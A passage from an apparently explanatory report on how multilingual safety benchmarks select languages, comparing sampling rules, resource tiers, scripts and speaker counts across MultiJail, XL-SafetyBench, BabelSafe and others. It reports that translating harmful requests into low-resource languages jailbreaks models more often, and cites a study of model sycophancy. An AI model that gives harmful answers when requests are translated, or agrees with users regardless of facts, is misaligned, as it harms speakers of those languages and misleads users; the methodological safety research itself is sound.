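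Both rules start with the language that has the largest total distance from all the others, then add the language farthest from it. After that, MaxSum adds the language with the largest total distance from those already chosen, while MaxMin adds the language whose distance to its nearest neighbour in the sample is largest.

Take four languages with these distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
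| A | – | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 10 | – | 2 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 2 | – | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

A has the largest total distance from the others, at 24, so both rules pick it first. They then add B, which is farthest from A, at 10. For the third place, MaxSum adds C because its total distance from A and B is 9 + 2 = 11, while D's is 5 + 5 = 10. MaxMin adds D because its smallest distance from either A or B is 5, while C's is 2.

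The MaxSum sample contains both B and C, even though their grammar is very similar, because C is so far from A. MaxSum is meant for variety samples, which should include extreme cases, and MaxMin for probability samples, which should avoid near-duplicates.

Neither rule involves chance, so two testers who start with the same list and features will get the same sample, and nobody can redraw until a convenient one turns up. But the usual formulas for a margin of error don't apply, even to a MaxMin sample, because the languages don't have known chances of selection. The first language picked is also always an unusual one.

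### Do the samples turn out more diverse?

Ploeger and colleagues compared six ways of drawing a sample of 20 languages from Grambank. For the convenience sample, they took the languages that appeared most often in their earlier survey of samples that researchers called typologically diverse. The figures for the three random methods are averages over ten draws.

| Method | Average distance | Feature values in common | Entropy |
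|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 0.72 | 69% | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.75 | 66% | 0.68 |
| Random by family | 0.75 | 65% | 0.69 |
| Random by genus | 0.76 | 64% | 0.70 |
| MaxMin | 0.84 | 57% | 0.82 |
| MaxSum | 0.86 | 55% | 0.86 |

The convenience sample was less diverse than languages drawn at random. Spreading the draws over families or genera improved diversity only slightly. MaxMin and MaxSum did much better, partly because the team measured diversity with the same Grambank features that the two rules use. The team did not test typologists' own procedures, such as the Diversity Value and Genus-Macroarea methods, which are more complex than the draws by family and genus.

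### Do they give a better estimate of how a model performs?

A more independent check compares the models' average score on 20 languages with their average on a much larger set. The team used Taxi1500, a test where models sort Bible verses into six topics, such as faith or violence. Taxi1500 and Grambank share 1,506 languages, so the true average over all of them is known. The models were mBERT from 2019, two sizes of XLM-R from 2020, and Glot500-m from 2023.

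| Languages | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large | Glot500-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,506 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Convenience | 39.7 | 56.8 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| Random | 14.3 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| Random by family | 12.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Random by genus | 13.5 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 12.9 |
| MaxMin | 13.7 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| MaxSum | 12.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

The convenience sample made every model look far better than it was. XLM-R base averaged 56.8% on it but 11.0% over all the languages. Random guessing among the six topics would score about 17%, so in most languages the model could not do the task.

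The convenience sample's scores were too high partly because it contains the languages that the models learned in pretraining. However, they were still too high when a repeat of the comparison used only each model's pretraining languages.

The case for choosing by grammar instead of genus is weaker. MaxMin came closer to the true figure for mBERT and Glot500-m, but the draws by genus came closer for both sizes of XLM-R. For XLM-R base, the draws by genus averaged 11.0, the true figure, while MaxMin gave 13.8. However, individual draws by genus had a standard deviation of 2.8, so a tester who made only one would typically have missed by about as much as MaxMin did. Even the plain random draws, at 13.0 for XLM-R base, were much closer to the true figure than the convenience sample.

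MaxSum underestimated the true average score for all four models. Ploeger and colleagues recommend it for worst-case estimates. But MaxSum selects languages with unusual grammar, which are not necessarily the ones in which a model does worst.

The translation results were similar. The team tested how well NLLB-200, a translation model Meta released in 2022, translated into English from the Latin-alphabet languages in one dataset. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The average over all the languages was 32.7. The convenience sample gave 46.6, MaxMin 31.5 and MaxSum 30.1. Random draws by family averaged 32.7 and by genus 33.0, both closer to the overall average than MaxMin, although individual draws varied by about a point. Because the test left out other scripts, it can't show whether the methods work as well across writing systems.

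The team also examined tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces before a model reads it. Text split into more pieces is slower and more expensive to process. The comparison covered 571 languages written in the Latin alphabet and included tokenizers from newer models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. For the same Bible verses, the convenience languages needed fewer pieces on average than the full set, and the languages chosen by MaxMin came closer to the full set's average.

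### Does grammar predict how safely a model answers?

All of these tests measure capability, and most of the models are old. mBERT and XLM-R can classify text but can't hold conversations, so they have no refusals to test. The 46-point gap on the convenience sample is therefore weak evidence of how much a current chatbot's unsafe rate would change if different languages were chosen. Safety scores also may not track capability, because nonsensical answers can lower an unsafe rate.

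No published study appears to test whether grammatical distance between languages predicts differences in safety. The closest is *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. It compared the probability each model assigned to an agreeing reply with the probability it assigned to a disagreeing or refusing one.

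The amount of digital text in each language explained 32% to 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised the figure to between 61% and 91%. The paper calls these "typological features", but neither is a feature of grammar. Part of the increase is automatic, because adding categories to an analysis of 38 languages can never reduce the share of variation it explains.

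*Lost in Translation?* (2026) claims more directly that safety gets worse with "linguistic distance". It compares its results in Indian languages with another team's results in European languages. The two teams used different models, and the paper says its models were smaller and less safe even in English. It describes the comparison as conceptual and leaves a controlled test for later work.

Some evidence suggests that safety training carries over better between similar languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found this for Polish and Czech and for Portuguese and Spanish. Lemofouet and colleagues also list structural differences between languages as a factor that affects the transfer of safety training. But Polish and Czech are close in family, vocabulary and location as well as in grammar, so we can't tell from this result which of these matters.

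*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) separated these factors more carefully for capability, testing seven recent open models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. Language characteristics including family, script, digital resources and distance from English together explained 79% of the differences between languages in understanding and 92% in reasoning. Distance from English in sentence structure had no clear effect of its own once the analysis included the other factors. The team warns that this distance overlaps with family and script, so grammar may still matter. But the result suggests that a tester who already balances family and script may gain little by adding grammar.

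*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives a reason to keep considering grammar. It compared models that were each trained on only one language and found that models had more similar internal representations (the patterns of numbers that encode text) when their languages had more similar sentence structure. Across 36 pairs of languages, this similarity in representations had a correlation of −0.60 with structural distance and −0.45 with distance in the family tree. But two models can represent sentences similarly and still differ in which requests they refuse.

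Even a firm link between grammar and capability might not carry over to safety. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and compared their scores on a general knowledge test with the share of attacks that got a harmful answer. Models with higher knowledge scores in a language tended to allow fewer successful attacks in it (correlation −0.47), but the link nearly disappeared (−0.03) after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. A model that was unusually capable in a language, relative to its own average and to other models, was therefore no more likely to be unusually safe in it. This does not rule out a general tendency for models to be less safe in languages they know less well, because subtracting the language averages removes any such pattern.

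Running the same safety test in many languages would test directly whether languages far apart in grammar differ more in their unsafe rates than those close together. The analysis would have to account for each language's family, script and amount of digital text. Researchers could also repeat the Taxi1500 comparison with unsafe rates to see whether MaxMin samples come closer to the overall rate than random ones. Shah and colleagues have released their data, so a first attempt with sycophancy would only require adding Grambank distances for whichever of their 38 languages Grambank covers.

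The choice of languages could depend on how researchers measure the distance between them. *URIEL+* (2024) compared distances from URIEL, the database behind lang2vec, with those from another formula that allows for dependencies between features. Across a set of language pairs, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.05, so they were almost unrelated. Two testers could both use MaxMin on the same list and pick different languages because they measured distance differently.

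### What grammar data leave out

Many of the languages that testers use are missing from Grambank or have too many gaps in their entries. After the team removed poorly described languages, the framework covered only 105 of the 195 languages in FLORES-200, a widely used translation dataset, and 7 of the 11 in XCOPA. A tester would have to choose among the rest in some other way.

The rules also don't factor in who uses a language. When Ploeger and colleagues used MaxSum to find the language that would add the most diversity to XCOPA, the result was Tariana, from a remote part of northwestern Brazil. Its grammar is unlike that of most languages in NLP datasets, but hardly anyone is likely to write to a chatbot in it. The researchers suggest first narrowing the frame to languages with available data and speakers who would benefit, rather than adding Tariana to every dataset. As an example, they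 started with languages that people had offered to annotate for another dataset. From the 17 that were new to that dataset and covered by Grambank, MaxSum selected Seri, an isolate.

Grambank contains no information about culture either, which the team acknowledges may be essential for some questions. Safety is probably one of them, because people in different places don't always express harmful requests the same way. Two languages with almost identical grammar could therefore need different test questions. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations of harmful requests with versions adapted to the local culture. It concluded that safety training centred on English captures this variation poorly, and that testers need more than translated benchmarks.

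The selection rules work with any distance between languages, not just grammatical distance. The team also used MaxMin with map coordinates to choose 20 languages spread around the world. A safety tester could use a distance that combines grammar, script and the amount of digital text, but would have to decide how much weight to give each, and no safety results exist yet to base that decision on.

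## How are languages grouped by data, script and number of speakers?

Safety researchers often group languages into resource tiers, usually high, medium and low, by how much data each language has. A paper might report that a model is less safe in "low-resource languages", meaning languages with little digital text or few labelled datasets. Researchers define the tiers differently, so the same language can be in different tiers in different tests. Researchers can also group languages by script or number of speakers, and these groupings partly overlap with the tiers.

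### Share of the web

The simplest definition groups languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Deng and colleagues took their cut-offs from an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT. They classed languages as high-resource if they made up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. For a pilot study before MultiJail, they sorted 30 languages into these tiers, with ten in each. The high tier included German, Chinese and Vietnamese, the medium tier included Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and the low tier included Bengali, Tamil and Swahili.

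Anyone can repeat this calculation from published statistics, but the tiers cover very different ranges. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, gives each language's share of pages in a 2026 crawl. English has 41% and Polish 2%, and both are in the high tier. The medium tier covers only a tenfold range. The low tier has no lower limit and includes Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, which have 0.0001% each, a thousandth of the medium tier's minimum.

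Low-resource languages can differ widely in how much data they have, even within the same part of the world. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested models in four African languages. Afrikaans and Swahili each had 0.0095% of Common Crawl, Zulu had 0.0011% and Xhosa had 0.0007%. All four are low-resource, but Afrikaans has almost 14 times the share of Xhosa. Tamil is also low-resource, and its share in the 2026 crawl is about 70 times that of Xhosa.

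The shares also depend on a program that guesses the language of each page. Burkert and colleagues think it undercounts pages in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

### Six classes of data

The other main definition comes from Pratik Joshi and colleagues, who in 2020 sorted languages into six classes based on both unlabelled data (plain text) and labelled data (text that people have annotated for a particular task). *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) combined the six classes into three tiers.

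| Class | Data available | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Left-Behinds | Virtually no text | Low |
| Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Low |
| Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Low |
| Rising Stars | A strong web presence, enough text for pretraining | Middle |
| Underdogs | A lot of text, less labelled data | High |
| Winners | The most text and the most labelled data | High |

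Yong and colleagues also give each tier's approximate share of the world's languages and its number of speakers. The last column is derived from their figures.

| Tier | Share of languages | Speakers | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94% | 1.2 billion | 16% |
| Middle | 4.5% | 1.8 billion | 23% |
| High | 1.5% | 4.7 billion | 61% |

An unsafe rate averaged over languages would depend almost entirely on the low tier, while one averaged over speakers would depend mostly on the high tier. The speaker counts add up to 7.7 billion, close to the world's population when Joshi's team published its classes, so they seem to include each person about once, even though many people speak more than one language.

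The low tier is again very broad, ranging from languages with virtually no text to languages with some labelled datasets. Testers can usually work only with its better-resourced languages. Yong and colleagues translated their requests with Google Translate, which then covered 77 low-resource languages, or about one in 85 if 94% of the world's 7,000 languages are low-resource.

The four low-resource languages in "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" were Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. None is among the ten low-resource languages in Deng and colleagues' pilot study, seven of which are from South Asia. Both papers concluded that models are less safe in low-resource languages, but they tested different ones and defined "low-resource" differently.

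### Why the same language ends up in different tiers

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applied the web-share cut-offs to the pilot study's 30 languages, using Common Crawl statistics from November 2024. With the two 2023 papers, this gives three classifications to compare.

| Language | Web share, MultiJail paper (2023) | Joshi classes in three tiers | Web share, November 2024 |
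|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Low | Middle | Medium |
| Arabic | Medium | High | Medium |
| Hindi | Medium | High | Medium |
| Thai | Medium | Middle | Medium |
| Italian | High | High | High |

The differences arise partly because web share counts pages of text, while the Joshi classes also take labelled data into account. Web share is also relative. Arabic has only 0.65% of the pages in the 2026 crawl, but the crawl is so large that this is still a lot of text. A language's share can fall while its amount of text grows, if text in other languages grows faster.

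The data also change over time. Only two of the 30 languages changed tier between the 2023 paper and the November 2024 statistics. Bengali moved from low to medium and Indonesian from medium to high. Yoo and colleagues also list the nine non-English languages of MultiJail with their original tiers, so Bengali is medium in one of their lists and low in another. Burkert and colleagues used the Joshi classes only as a rough check because the classes predate GPT-4 and, in the team's view, underrate several languages whose digital position has since improved.

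The cut-offs are round numbers, and some languages are close to them. Indonesian makes up 1.10% of the 2026 crawl and Korean 0.84%, so Indonesian is classed as high-resource and Korean as medium-resource, although Indonesian's share is much closer to Korean's than to English's.

Moving one language to another tier can change a test's main finding. In MultiJail, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from 4.34% in the high-resource tier to 11.32% in the medium tier and 14.92% in the low tier. Each tier had only three languages, and Bengali, at 28.25%, was by far the worst in the low tier. If Bengali counts as medium-resource, as it did by November 2024, the medium average rises to 15.56% and the low average falls to 8.26%, which makes the low tier appear safer than the medium one.

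| Model and tier | Bengali as low | Bengali as medium |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, medium | 11.32% | 15.56% |
| ChatGPT, low | 14.92% | 8.26% |
| GPT-4, medium | 4.13% | 6.27% |
| GPT-4, low | 10.16% | 8.89% |

GPT-4's low tier is still the less safe of the two, but the gap shrinks from about 6 points to under 3. The high tier is the safest for both models either way.

The pilot study is stronger evidence that ChatGPT was less safe in low-resource languages, even though it used only 15 harmful requests. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in the high-resource tier to 55% in the low-resource tier. Each tier had ten languages, so whatever the rate in Bengali was, the low-resource average without it would still have been between 50% and 61%.

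### Combining several measures

Some researchers combine several measures into a composite tier. Burkert and colleagues used three. A language's share of Common Crawl measures how much text it has online. Digital Language Support measures how many digital tools exist for it, on five levels from "Still" to "Thriving". A 13-level scale, from international to extinct, measures official support and whether parents pass the language on to their children.

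The team then made several decisions by judgement. It put Korean and Arabic in the top tier, above Czech and Indonesian, which have a larger share of the web. Its reason was that every major AI company does dedicated training and testing in Korean and Arabic. A model may be safer in a language its developer has specifically worked on, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether companies have done this work.

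The team also used judgement to set the boundary between the middle and bottom tiers. Kyrgyz has 0.013% of the crawl, Tagalog 0.010% and Khmer 0.009%. Khmer has the smallest share but is the only one of the three in the middle tier. The team promoted it because it has good digital support and is the sole national language of Cambodia, where the web is mostly in Khmer. Tagalog is in the bottom tier because the web in the Philippines is mostly in English.

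These decisions change the tier of 10 of the 30 languages. Under the simple web-share cut-offs, Korean and Arabic would move down to the medium tier, and Czech and Indonesian would move up to the high tier. Nepali, Albanian, Tamil, Basque, Icelandic and Khmer would drop from medium to low.

Burkert and colleagues publish the values for every language and explain most of their exceptions, so readers can check the tiers. For example, the stated rule for the top tier requires a "Thriving" rating. Polish is in that tier but is rated only "Vital", and it isn't listed as an exception.

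*MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models follow instructions in 23 languages, is less transparent about how it groups them. It combines each language's number of speakers, online presence, available language technology, and ease of sharing resources with related languages, then adjusts the result with advice from linguists and native speakers. It gives no weights or cut-offs, so another team could not work out where a new language belongs.

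Their last measure also makes the tier depend partly on language family. Romanian is rated higher because of the tools and text it shares with other Romance languages, while Georgian is rated lower because it has no widely used relatives. This makes sense if models transfer what they learn between related languages, but a tester who used these tiers and also divided languages by family would count family twice.

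The two composite systems also classify some languages differently. Burkert and colleagues put Korean in the top tier and Tamil in the middle tier, while Liu and colleagues class Korean as medium and Tamil as low. Burkert and colleagues put Tagalog in the bottom tier, but Liu and colleagues class Filipino, its standardised form, as medium.

A composite tier can correct for obvious problems with web share, such as undercounted scripts, but it also partly reflects the researchers' opinions. If a paper also gives each language's web share and the date of the crawl, readers can regroup the results themselves.

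### How much a tier tells a tester

The amount of text available in a language predicts some model abilities well. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's web share. Each tenfold increase in share is an equal step on a logarithmic scale, so the result suggests that sorting the languages into three groups loses differences within the low tier that also matter.

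Liu and colleagues' results show that scores can vary widely within a tier. Averaged over five models, the score for following instructions was 78.7% in the high tier, 74.5% in the medium tier and 62.0% in the low tier. But Kyrgyz, the best low-resource language, scored 68.0%, almost the same as Hindi and Bengali in the medium tier, while Quechua, also low-resource, scored 46.5%. The 21-point gap between Kyrgyz and Quechua was larger than the gap between the high and low averages. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores themselves are out of date.

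Yoo and colleagues found a similar pattern inside a model, in research more closely related to safety. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when it answered as an assistant and when it played other characters. The difference between the two gives a direction in the model's internal space, and earlier work had linked this direction to attacks that ask a model to play a character. The team calculated the direction for each language and measured its similarity to the English one, where 1 means the two directions are the same.

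The average similarity was 0.85 for high-resource languages, 0.78 for medium-resource languages and 0.58 for low-resource languages. Across the 30 languages, similarity had a rank correlation of 0.77 with web share, but the correlation was only 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B. These figures measure the models' internal workings rather than rates of unsafe responses, so they show only that web share is related to something that may affect safety.

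Chinese was an exception, with one of the largest web shares but a similarity to English of only 0.62 in Qwen. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen's Chinese developer probably trained it on more Chinese text than the language's share of Common Crawl suggests. Web share only approximates the makeup of a model's training data, so the same language may be high-resource for one developer's model and medium-resource for another's.

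### Script

A script is a writing system, such as the Latin alphabet, Cyrillic or Devanagari, which is used for Hindi and Nepali. Script matters in testing because a model's tokenizer may split some scripts into many more pieces than others. It also affects how testers check the answers. Liu and colleagues' automatic checks had to allow for Bengali numerals and the wider punctuation marks of Chinese and Japanese. The models in their study did particularly badly on instructions about punctuation in some non-Latin scripts, such as Telugu.

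Languages with the same script are not always related. The Latin-script languages in M-GATE include English, Indonesian, Finnish, Basque, Kinyarwanda and Quechua, which are all from different families. Related languages can have different scripts. Arabic, Maltese and Tigrinya are all Semitic, but Arabic uses the Arabic script, Maltese the Latin alphabet and Tigrinya the Ge'ez script. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand each other in everyday conversation, but the two languages have different scripts, and Hindi is medium-resource by web share while Urdu is low-resource.

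Some languages use more than one script. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin. Kurdish has two competing standards. Kurmanji mostly uses the Latin alphabet, while Sorani uses the Arabic script. Burkert and colleagues left Kurdish out because their test needed languages with a single accepted standard. A safety tester who includes a language with more than one script has to say which script the test used, since a result in one may not hold in another.

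Script and tier often overlap, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects a model's safety. In the 30-language pilot study, seven of the ten high-resource languages use the Latin alphabet, compared with two in the medium tier and two in the low tier. A difference in safety between the high and low tiers could therefore be partly due to script.

M-GATE partly avoids this problem because each of its three tiers has six languages in the Latin alphabet and four in other scripts. However, the 12 languages in other scripts each use a different one. If a model did badly in Khmer, no second language in the Khmer script could help show whether the script or the language was responsible.

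### Number of speakers

The number of speakers matters because it gives a rough idea of how many people an unsafe model could affect. Some sources count only first-language speakers, while others, including M-GATE, also count people who learned the language later. English has over 1.5 billion speakers on the wider count, most of whom learned it as a second language.

The number of speakers also depends on which varieties are counted as one language. Burkert and colleagues tested the Cusco-Collao variety of Quechua, which has fewer than 1 million speakers. Peru's 2017 census counted 3.8 million native speakers of all Quechua varieties in the country, and Quechuan languages have about 7 million speakers in total. A tester who calls the language "Quechua" could cite any of these figures, but a test in the Cusco-Collao variety can't show that a model is safe for all 7 million speakers.

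A language with many speakers does not necessarily have much text. Tamil and Basque have the same share of the 2026 crawl, 0.049%, but Tamil has 85 million speakers and Basque 750,000. The crawl may undercount Tamil because of its script, but probably not by enough to explain a hundredfold difference in pages per speaker. Icelandic has about 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog, even though both use the Latin alphabet.

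Bengali is the best-known example in safety testing. Deng and colleagues describe it as having limited internet resources and 285 million native speakers, a figure they take from Wikipedia's article on the Bengali people. Bengali is in the middle tier of the Joshi classes but in the low tier in MultiJail. Moving it to the low tier of the Joshi classes would raise that tier's total from 1.2 billion speakers to almost 1.5 billion, so the 1.2 billion figure can't be used with tiers based on web share.

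The number of people who speak a language is also a poor guide to how many will use a chatbot in it. Someone who speaks Tagalog at home may write to a model in English, the language of most websites in the Philippines. To find out how many people an unsafe answer in Tagalog would reach, a tester needs the number of users who write in Tagalog, which usually only the company running the chatbot knows.

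### Why the groupings can't all be combined

Choosing at least one language from every combination of tier, script and family doesn't work, as M-GATE shows. Its three tiers, 13 scripts and 15 family groups (14 families, with Basque counted separately) make 585 possible combinations, but its 30 languages fill only 22 of them. Separating languages with at least 50 million speakers from smaller ones doubles the number of possible combinations to 1,170, of which 24 are filled.

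Most of the empty combinations don't matter, because no such languages exist. For example, nobody writes a Quechuan language in the Thai script. Broader categories make it easier to see which gaps matter. The table below sorts M-GATE's languages by M-GATE tier, by whether they use the Latin alphabet, and by number of speakers.

| Tier | Latin, 50 million or more | Latin, fewer | Other scripts, 50 million or more | Other scripts, fewer |
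|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Only two of the 12 combinations are now empty. One of them, bottom-tier languages with many speakers and a non-Latin script, matters because Bengali belonged there under MultiJail's definition. Whether it is empty in M-GATE depends on how the tiers are defined, since Tamil would be low-resource under the web-share cut-offs and would fill it.

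Even with these broad categories, a test of ten languages could not cover all 12 combinations, and taking two from each would require 24 languages.

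## How did the main safety benchmarks pick their languages?

Safety benchmarks can't cover every kind of language, and their papers usually explain the choice of languages in a paragraph or less. They tend to name a goal, such as covering several language families, without describing a procedure that would lead another team to the same list.

### Filling the tiers by judgement

For MultiJail's pilot study, Deng and colleagues sorted languages into three tiers by their share of the web and picked ten from each. For MultiJail itself, they kept three from each tier and added English.

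| Tier | Pilot study | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| High | Russian, German, Chinese, Japanese, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Vietnamese | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese |
| Medium | Indonesian, Swedish, Arabic, Farsi, Korean, Greek, Thai, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Hindi | Arabic, Korean, Thai |
| Low | Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese, Swahili | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |

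The cut-offs determine a language's tier, but not which languages represent that tier. Polish, for instance, has 2% of the 2026 crawl but isn't among the ten high-resource languages. The team says the 30 languages cover a wide range of linguistic characteristics and gives no other reason for choosing them.

It says even less about the final nine languages, only that the team selected three from each category "based on the preliminary study". This could mean the team reused the pilot's tiers, or that the pilot's results influenced the choice. The difference matters because choosing languages in which ChatGPT had already done badly would raise the average unsafe rate.

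The nine languages the team chose come from an unusually wide range of families. Seventeen of the 30 pilot languages are Indo-European, but only two of the final nine are (Italian and Bengali). Picking three languages at random from each tier of ten would give about five Indo-European languages on average, and two or fewer less than 2% of the time. The nine also cover eight of the pilot's ten language families. The team probably tried to spread its choices across families, though it doesn't say so.

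Testing many languages briefly and then a few in depth is a sensible way to use a small budget. The pilot used 15 requests in each of 30 languages, or 450 in all, while MultiJail has 315 requests in each of nine languages, or 2,835 translations. Inglese's study of middle voice had a similar design, but he chose languages for the second step by a rule, keeping every language where the first step had found middle voice.

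For both steps, the team chose from the languages that Google Translate covers. They used it to translate the pilot's requests and, in MultiJail, to translate the models' answers into English for the judge. Answers in any other language would have had to be judged in a different way.

In their 2023 test of GPT-4, Yong and colleagues also used their judgement to fill three tiers. They based the tiers on the Joshi classes instead of web share and chose four languages for each tier, plus English.

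| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| High | Mandarin Chinese, Arabic, Italian, Hindi |
| Middle | Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew |
| Low | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani |

Unlike Deng's team, Yong's team explained why they varied their languages. They covered different regions and language families so that their findings would generalise. The low tier is the most varied, with four languages from four families and from southern Africa, Scotland, Asia and South America. The other eight include four Indo-European languages and two Semitic ones. The 12 languages represent seven families, fewer than MultiJail's nine languages do, even though only Yong's team named family as a criterion.

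Yong and colleagues could choose from many languages because they used Google Translate and didn't need to find anyone who could translate 520 requests into Hmong or Guarani. The tool covered 77 low-resource languages, from which there are about 1.4 million ways to choose four. Wanting different regions and families rules out many of these sets but still leaves more than one. Another team with the same aims could have chosen Yoruba, Welsh, Khmer and Quechua.

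### Covering one region

IndicSafe covers 12 languages, all from South Asia. Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu belong to the Indo-Aryan branch of Indo-European, while Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam are Dravidian. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri justify the choice by pointing out that these languages have 1.2 billion speakers and make up a small share of training data and safety datasets.

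The paper calls these the "major" Indic languages but doesn't define the word. A minimum number of speakers can't explain the list, because it includes Nepali, which has fewer than 20 million native speakers, but leaves out Bhojpuri, which has about 50 million speakers. Official status may have influenced the choice, since Nepali is the official language of Nepal and India's census counts Bhojpuri as a form of Hindi.

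Pattnayak and Chowdhuri asked whether models judge the same request in the same way across the languages of one region, and a regional set suits that question. The set also supports the paper's more general conclusion that safety doesn't reliably carry over from one language to another, because counterexamples from a single region are enough to show this. It can't support an estimate of how safe models are across the world's languages.

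### Reusing earlier prompts and lists

Designers often build on earlier benchmarks. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests models that accept images as well as text. In some of its prompts, the text carries most of the risk. The researchers took about a quarter of these prompts from XSafety, a text-only benchmark from 2023, and translated them along with their other English prompts.

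Their ten languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Finnish, Russian and Spanish. They write that they deliberately covered diverse language families and scripts, but they don't describe a rule for choosing languages within them. Six are Indo-European, and three of those (English, German and Norwegian) belong to the same genus. Six of the ten use the Latin alphabet.

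Eight of Lingua-SafetyBench's ten languages are also in XSafety, which has Hindi and Bengali instead of Norwegian and Finnish. Hindi and Bengali together have more than 500 million native speakers, while Norwegian and Finnish have about ten million. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they started from XSafety's list. The overlap could be a coincidence, since both lists contain all six official languages of the United Nations, which many teams would include anyway.

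Researchers who run an existing benchmark on new models inherit its whole language list. Zhang and colleagues did this when they ran MultiJail on 61 model configurations, as did Yoo and colleagues when they studied the pilot's 30 languages. This lets anyone compare the new results with the old ones, but it also means that one team's judgement in 2023 determines which languages many later teams learn about.

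Averaging scores over several benchmarks still leaves language coverage uneven. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails, which are separate models that check requests and answers for unsafe content. It tested them on its own benchmark and six earlier ones, including MultiJail, XSafety, RTP-LX and PolyGuardPrompts, and averaged the scores. Chinese and Arabic are in both MultiJail and XSafety, so they count at least twice in the average. A language in only one of the six counts once, and most of the world's languages aren't included at all.

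The original reasons for a list also tend to disappear when other researchers reuse it. Later papers usually report how many languages XSafety covers and how its designers translated the prompts, but not why they chose those languages. The same is true of three other sets:

- **Aya Red-teaming (2024):** People wrote harmful prompts directly in eight languages and labelled each one as a global or a local harm.
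- **RTP-LX (2024):** This set has toxic prompts in 28 languages, which people translated and adapted from English.
- **LinguaSafe (2025):** Its 12 languages combine prompts written in the language, translations, and "transcreated" prompts, which translators rewrote to suit the local culture.

PolyGuardPrompts (2025) covers 17 languages, the same number as PolyGuard, a guardrail its designers also built. This helps explain the choice, since the test set can check whether the guardrail works in the languages its developers intended. It provides little evidence about languages they left out of both.

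### Choosing countries instead of languages

*XL-SafetyBench* picks ten countries first, then pairs each with one language. Seven of the countries are paired with the language that shares their name: France, Germany, Spain, Türkiye, Japan, South Korea and Indonesia. The other three pairs are English for the United States, Hindi for India and Arabic for the United Arab Emirates.

The team explains its choice of languages more fully than most. It wanted a range of legal systems, religious norms and taboos, and languages with different scripts and medium to high resources. It also wanted places with active local AI development, so that it could test whether models trained on regional text understand the local culture. It tested 27 local models, three from each country except the United States.

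These aims partly conflict. A country without its own language models might add a new legal system or set of taboos, but the team couldn't have used it to study local models. Countries that develop their own models tend to have more digital text and more trained staff, which may make them unlike the places where models are least safe. The second aim excludes low-resource languages. The team doesn't say how it weighted the three aims, so the final choice was a judgement.

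It acknowledges that this judgement left Western Europe over-represented compared with South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. It also includes no country from Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. Staffing may also have influenced the choice, since two native speakers checked the material for each country, and 10 of these 20 people were co-authors of the paper.

Zhao and colleagues chose the countries for their BabelSafe benchmark by their AI rules. The team collected 17 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from 13 countries. A language model extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, and the team used these rules to generate prompts in that language. BabelSafe has 13 "language settings" but only 12 languages, because France and Canada each have a French setting.

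Zhao and colleagues write that they chose their sources according to which policy documents were available. This gives them a clearer selection criterion than most benchmarks have, since a language can be included only if some government has written suitable rules in it. The rules don't have to be in force. Turkish is included because of a draft bill, and Portuguese because of a proposed Brazilian law.

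The frame still leaves the team to choose which languages to include. For Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish, the only source is the European Union's AI Act, which is also one of the sources for French. The EU publishes its laws in 24 languages, so the Act was also available in Polish, Greek, Finnish and Maltese. The team doesn't explain why it used some of the EU's languages and not others.

Results for a language can also depend on the country a benchmark pairs it with. XL-SafetyBench pairs Arabic with the United Arab Emirates, while BabelSafe pairs it with Saudi Arabia. A model could do well on one and badly on the other because the two countries' laws and customs differ, even if it handles Arabic equally well in both. XL-SafetyBench says it can't separate the effect of language from that of country, because each language appears with only one country. It lists comparing countries that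 share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina, as future work.

### The lists side by side

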